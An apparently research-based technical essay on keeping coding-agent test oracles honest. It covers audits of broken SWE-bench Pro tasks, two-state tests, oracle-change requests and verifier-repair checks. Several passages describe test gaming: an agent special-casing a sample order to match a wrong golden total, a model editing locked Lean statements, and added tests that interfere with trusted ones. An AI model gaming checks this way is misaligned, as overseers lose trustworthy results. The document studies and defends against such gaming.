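Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves in a very simple setting that one unchangeable part can make a correct repair impossible. The study runs no language models. Its programs are trees of logical operators. Each program takes yes-or-no inputs (four, eight, sixteen and so on) and combines them in pairs, using AND, OR or XOR at each junction, until one result remains. A repair may change these operators only where it has permission.

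The original program uses AND everywhere. The desired program should return 1 if all the inputs in the left half are 1, or all those in the right half are:

f(v) = (v₁ ∧ … ∧ v_{d/2}) ∨ (v_{d/2+1} ∧ … ∧ v_d)

Changing the root from AND to OR is enough. If the root has to stay AND, no other change will work. When the left inputs are 1 and the right inputs are 0, the result should be 1. But AND, OR and XOR all return 0 when both inputs are 0, so the right half gives 0 whatever operators the repair puts there, and the AND at the root then returns 0.

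Better search doesn't increase the number of target programs that can be reached. With eight inputs and every operator editable, using counterexamples from failed attempts cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10, but the search could reach the same 2,187 programs with or without them. When only the bottom row was editable, it could reach only 81 either way.

In Lu's proof, the part that can't be changed is in the program, so the proof applies most directly to a source file that a project has protected by mistake. A wrong golden output has a similar effect, except that an agent can still pass the test dishonestly. It could charge 8% on every order except the sample order, and return 64.47 for that one. Keeping the wrong total locked therefore rewards an agent for special-casing the sample order.

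### How often tests are wrong

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

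The result reversed OpenAI's own advice from February, when *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark.

The audit found four main kinds of fault, which need different corrections.

| Fault | Effect | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Rejects correct programs over details the task never stated | Edit the test |
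| Underspecified task | Leaves out something the hidden tests require | State the requirement or stop testing it |
| Low-coverage test | Accepts incomplete work | Add a test |
| Misleading task | Points the agent towards the wrong behaviour | Correct the description, or the test if that is what's wrong |

A high pass rate doesn't rule out such faults. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

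The 30% figure doesn't apply to ordinary projects. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from past changes to real software, and OpenAI notes that people wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after long discussion. An agent working for the maintainers can ask them what they meant, if the project gives it a way to.

### A permitted way to stop

An agent that finds an outdated total should be able to stop without that counting as a failure. Zhong and colleagues found that some models cheated much less when they could ask for human help. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a prompt discourages stopping.

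Researchers altered 50 theorems written in Lean, usually making them false, and locked the altered statements. They then asked the model Qwen3.5-122B to prove these statements, running each task twice with the default prompt and twice with a prompt that forbade giving up.

| Outcome | Default prompt (100 runs) | Giving up forbidden (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the file unchanged | 78 | 25 |
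| Returned a file that didn't compile | 6 | 55 |
| Returned a proof that the gate accepted | 11 | 12 |
| Changed a locked statement or left a proof unfinished, and the gate refused the file | 5 | 8 |

Forbidding the model to give up mostly produced broken files. The increase from five refused files to eight is too small to mean much.

Under the default prompt, the gate refused five files. In one of them, the model had repaired the theorem statement by restoring a condition that the researchers had removed. The gate was right to refuse the change because the model had no authority to make it. In a real project, such a refusal should lead to a request for review so that the correction isn't lost.

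A useful report names the test, gives the reason for doubting it and proposes a correction. Returning the file unchanged doesn't explain what is wrong. During training, developers could reward only the reports that a reviewer upholds, because an agent rewarded for every report would learn to stop whenever a task was hard.

### Changing the golden invoice

For the new tax rate, the route could work as follows:

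1. The agent leaves `golden_invoice.txt` alone and files an oracle-change request. The request gives the old and proposed totals, cites the law and its starting date, and shows the calculation: 59.97 × 1.08 = 64.7676, which rounds to 64.77.
2. A reviewer who knows the tax rules reads the law, checks the date and repeats the calculation.
3. If the reviewer approves, a trusted job regenerates the golden invoice on a separate branch and lists every line that differs. Only the total should change.
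4. The job runs the new check on the old program, where it must fail, and on a corrected program, where it must pass.
5. The job updates the hashes in the integrity record and records who approved the change and why. This version becomes the new baseline.
6. The agent starts again from that baseline and changes only `invoice.py`. Its earlier test results no longer count.
7. Once the gate accepts the source patch, the project merges it together with the approved golden invoice.

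The evidence in step 1 has to come from outside the program, as the law and the calculation do.

Step 3 can undo this if the job saves whatever a program prints. Suppose the job runs the agent's draft, which applies the new rate but truncates the total instead of rounding it. The job would save 64.76, and the oracle would then fail any program that printed the correct total. The job should compare the output with the total the reviewer calculated and stop if they differ.

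The source and the golden invoice can change together in the last step, despite whole-patch rejection, because each has already gone through its own check. The gate must also retest any other open patches, because they passed against the old total.

The reviewer may decide that the request is only partly right. If the new rate starts on 1 January, invoices for earlier orders should still use 7.5%. The better correction is then to date the sample order in December, keep its total of 64.47, and add the same order dated in January with a total of 64.77. This would also catch a program that applies the new rate to old orders.

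### The two-state test

Step 4 is a two-state test, like the one the Qwen Team applies to its training tasks. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PonyEval*, used it to build a benchmark of 291 repair tasks in the programming language Pony. For an old program R, a developer's fix F and a test T, they required:

- R + T fails
- R + F + T passes

Requiring the test to fail before the fix excludes tests of behaviour that was already correct. Requiring it to pass after the fix excludes tests that fail for a reason the fix doesn't address. Both runs use the same test, command and software versions. A missing package or a failed compiler setup doesn't count as the required failure, because it isn't evidence of a fault in the program.

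For the invoice, the old program prints 64.47 and the corrected one prints 64.77.

| Proposed check | Old program | Corrected program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total is 64.77 | Fails | Passes | Admit |
| Total is 64.47 | Passes | Fails | Refuse |
| Total is 64.47 or 64.77 | Passes | Passes | Refuse |
| Total is more than 64.50 | Fails | Passes | Admit, although it would also accept 90.00 |

The last row shows why a reviewer is still necessary. Three separate language-model reviewers examined all 291 tasks in the benchmark and unanimously marked 32 (11%) for exclusion, although every one had passed the two-state test. The reviewers may share errors, so the 11% is only a rough guide.

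Xie and colleagues took nearly all their tests from developers, but a model wrote three. If a reviewer requested a change to one of those three, the revised test had to go through the whole process again. Requests to change an oracle need the same rule, because an edit made after approval may change what the test accepts.

The two-state test needs adjusting when the program was right and only the test was wrong. If someone had mistyped the golden total as 64.50 under the old tax rate, the corrected test would pass on the existing program, so the two-state test would reject the correction. The job can instead put a known bug, such as the old truncation, into a temporary copy of the program and confirm that the corrected test fails on that copy.

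### Rewriting a test to fit a program

An overly strict test is a harder case, because the request to change it usually comes after a particular program has failed, and the new test may then be written to suit that program. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a procedure for such requests in a benchmark where coding agents fix bugs over several turns with a simulated user.

The requests come from a model that judges the agents' work, and the coding agents can't file them. Each request must include a rewritten test that can run. The system then applies three checks in order:

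1. The rewritten test passes on the agent's program, and the existing regression tests still pass.
2. The rewritten test fails on the unmodified program.
3. A reviewing model from a different developer agrees that the test still requires the same behaviour.

If the reviewer is unavailable, the system refuses the request. It granted 51.2% of requests and refused 62, which implies about 127 in total.

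| First check that the request failed | Refused requests |
|---|---|
| Agent's program | 47 |
| Unmodified program | 6 |
| Review | 9 |

Most refusals required no judgement about what the test meant, because the program either failed even the test rewritten for it or broke something else. About 74 requests reached the reviewer, who refused roughly one in eight.

One approved request concerned the test for a function that estimates a battery's charge from its voltage. The original test called the function by the name used in the maintainer's fix, which the agent could not have known. The rewritten test found the function under its new name and kept all 22 expected results.

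One refused request was to rewrite a test that checked what two public functions returned. The new version instead intercepted values inside the program, and it accepted a single path where the task required an optional list of paths. It passed both runs, so only the review could stop the change.

The review can still let a weaker test through. In another request, the reviewer noted that the rewritten test no longer checked some of the original fields, but approved the request anyway. A project could require the requester to list every check that the new test drops and give a reason for each.

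Wu and colleagues use a rewritten test only for the run that prompted it. An ordinary project should normally correct the test for everyone, because otherwise the next agent that chooses a different function name will fail in the same way.

### Letting agents add tests

Many projects will want agents to write tests for new features without going through a full request each time. An add-only rule lets agents add test files in a separate folder but not change existing ones. Agents can then increase coverage but can't correct a wrong test. For example, if an agent adds a test that expects 64.77 for the undated sample order while the golden invoice still has 64.47, no program can pass both without detecting which test is running.

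Added tests can also disturb the existing ones without editing them:

- A new settings file or shared helper may load automatically and affect the whole run.
- A new file may have the same name as a module that an existing test imports, and replace it.
- A test may leave data behind in a database, or overwrite a golden output while running.
- Slow tests may use up the time limit before the trusted tests finish.

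The gate can avoid most of these problems by running the trusted tests in a clean environment that doesn't contain the agent's tests. It can then run the agent's tests in a separate environment. If one of them fails, the gate may block the patch, but passing them should never make up for a failed trusted test.

An added test may also be wrong, as some of Codex CLI's were in Dhuri's experiment. If the project automatically protected every merged test, such a mistake would become part of the oracle. Added tests should stay editable until they have passed a two-state test and a review. A test meant to preserve existing behaviour passes on the old program by design, so the job can again run it on a copy with a deliberate bug instead.

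### Repairing the scoring code

A mistake in the scoring code can affect every task that uses it, and so can a bad repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a system in which a model repairs weaknesses in verifiers. It accepts a repair only after three checks:

1. A review confirms that the repair hasn't removed or weakened an important check without replacing it, hidden the tests, or changed what counts as completing the task.
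2. Every available solution known to be legitimate still passes.
3. A model with no access to the reference solution or the verifier's code solves the original task from scratch, and its solution passes.

The researchers then left out the checks, separately and together, and had Claude Opus 5 attempt 102 Terminal-Bench tasks honestly with the repaired verifiers.

| Checks on each repair | Honest attempts that passed |
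|---|---|
| No repairs (original verifiers) | 93.1% |
| All three checks | 91.2% |
| No replay of known solutions | 87.6% |
| No fresh solve | 91.5% |
| No review | 93.5% |
| None of the three | 71.2% |

Without any checks, the repairs made the verifiers reject legitimate work much more often. Leaving out only the fresh solve made no clear difference, perhaps because the other checks catch most of the same faults. The pass rate without a review is slightly higher than with all three checks, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because a weakened verifier also passes more programs.

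A fresh solve can expose a bad repair that the known solutions miss. In one task, to write a command-line program that classifies images, a repair shortened the list of files that the system copies to the verifier. All 11 known solutions still passed, but the fresh solution failed because it used an extra file that was no longer on the list, so the system refused the repair. The next version restored that file and kept the stronger checks on image content. All 11 old solutions and another fresh one then passed.

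Before changing its scoring code, a project can similarly replay source patches it accepted in the past. It can then give a fresh agent only the written requirements and check whether that agent's correct solution passes. Recorded model charges for the full repair process averaged $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, excluding some of the reviewing calls.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repair verifiers while a model is training on them. Each repair must leave the specification and scored assertions intact, reject the program that prompted it, and accept known good solutions. The checks don't include a fresh attempt to solve the task, but the last two together offer some protection against false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags a valid program, the repair would have to reject that program while accepting an equivalent one.

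This argument assumes that all valid programs get the same test results. But in the battery example, a repaired test that required the maintainer's function name would reject the flagged program and accept the reference solution, although both are correct. The assumption is weakest where tests are too strict, a fault the SWE-bench Pro audit often found.

### When an approval goes out of date

Che and colleagues address the different problem of identifying which human approvals still hold after a change. A person has to judge whether a Lean statement means what its author intended. If a definition that the statement relies on changes, that judgement can become outdated even though nobody has edited the statement.

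The ProofPatch tool stores each review decision with hashes of the statement and of every project definition it depends on. If the statement or any of those definitions changes in substance, the decision goes back to the reviewer. A reviewer can also lock a statement or definition, and the gate then rejects any patch that changes it, whether a person or an agent wrote the patch.

In one example, a patch rewrites a function that keeps a number within a range. Every proof still works, and a line-by-line comparison shows only one changed line, but the new function gives different results when the range is empty. The gate blocks the patch because the definition is locked, and it sends back six of the seven recorded reviews.

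The researchers tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of successive file versions from Lean's mathematics library, with an invented approval for each of 12,898 theorems. It sent back 118 approvals. Comparing only the text of the theorem statements would have missed 78 of those and sent back 54 others needlessly. ProofPatch made no errors on this measure, but only because the study defined a relevant change the same way the tool does.

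The locks also stopped ordinary work. With every declaration locked, the gate blocked 28 of the 229 revisions, all of which were real changes by the library's maintainers. Locking only reviewed declarations would block fewer revisions, but the blocked ones would still need a way to be approved.

The approval of the new golden invoice similarly depends on the test, the comparison helper and the tolerance. If someone later changes the helper to allow a difference of 50 cents, the golden file's hash stays the same, but the test would accept 64.47 again. The project can store the hashes of all three with the approval and ask the reviewer to look again when any of them changes. Most programming languages have no equivalent of Lean's check that two definitions mean the same thing, so some of these reviews will be triggered by formatting changes alone.
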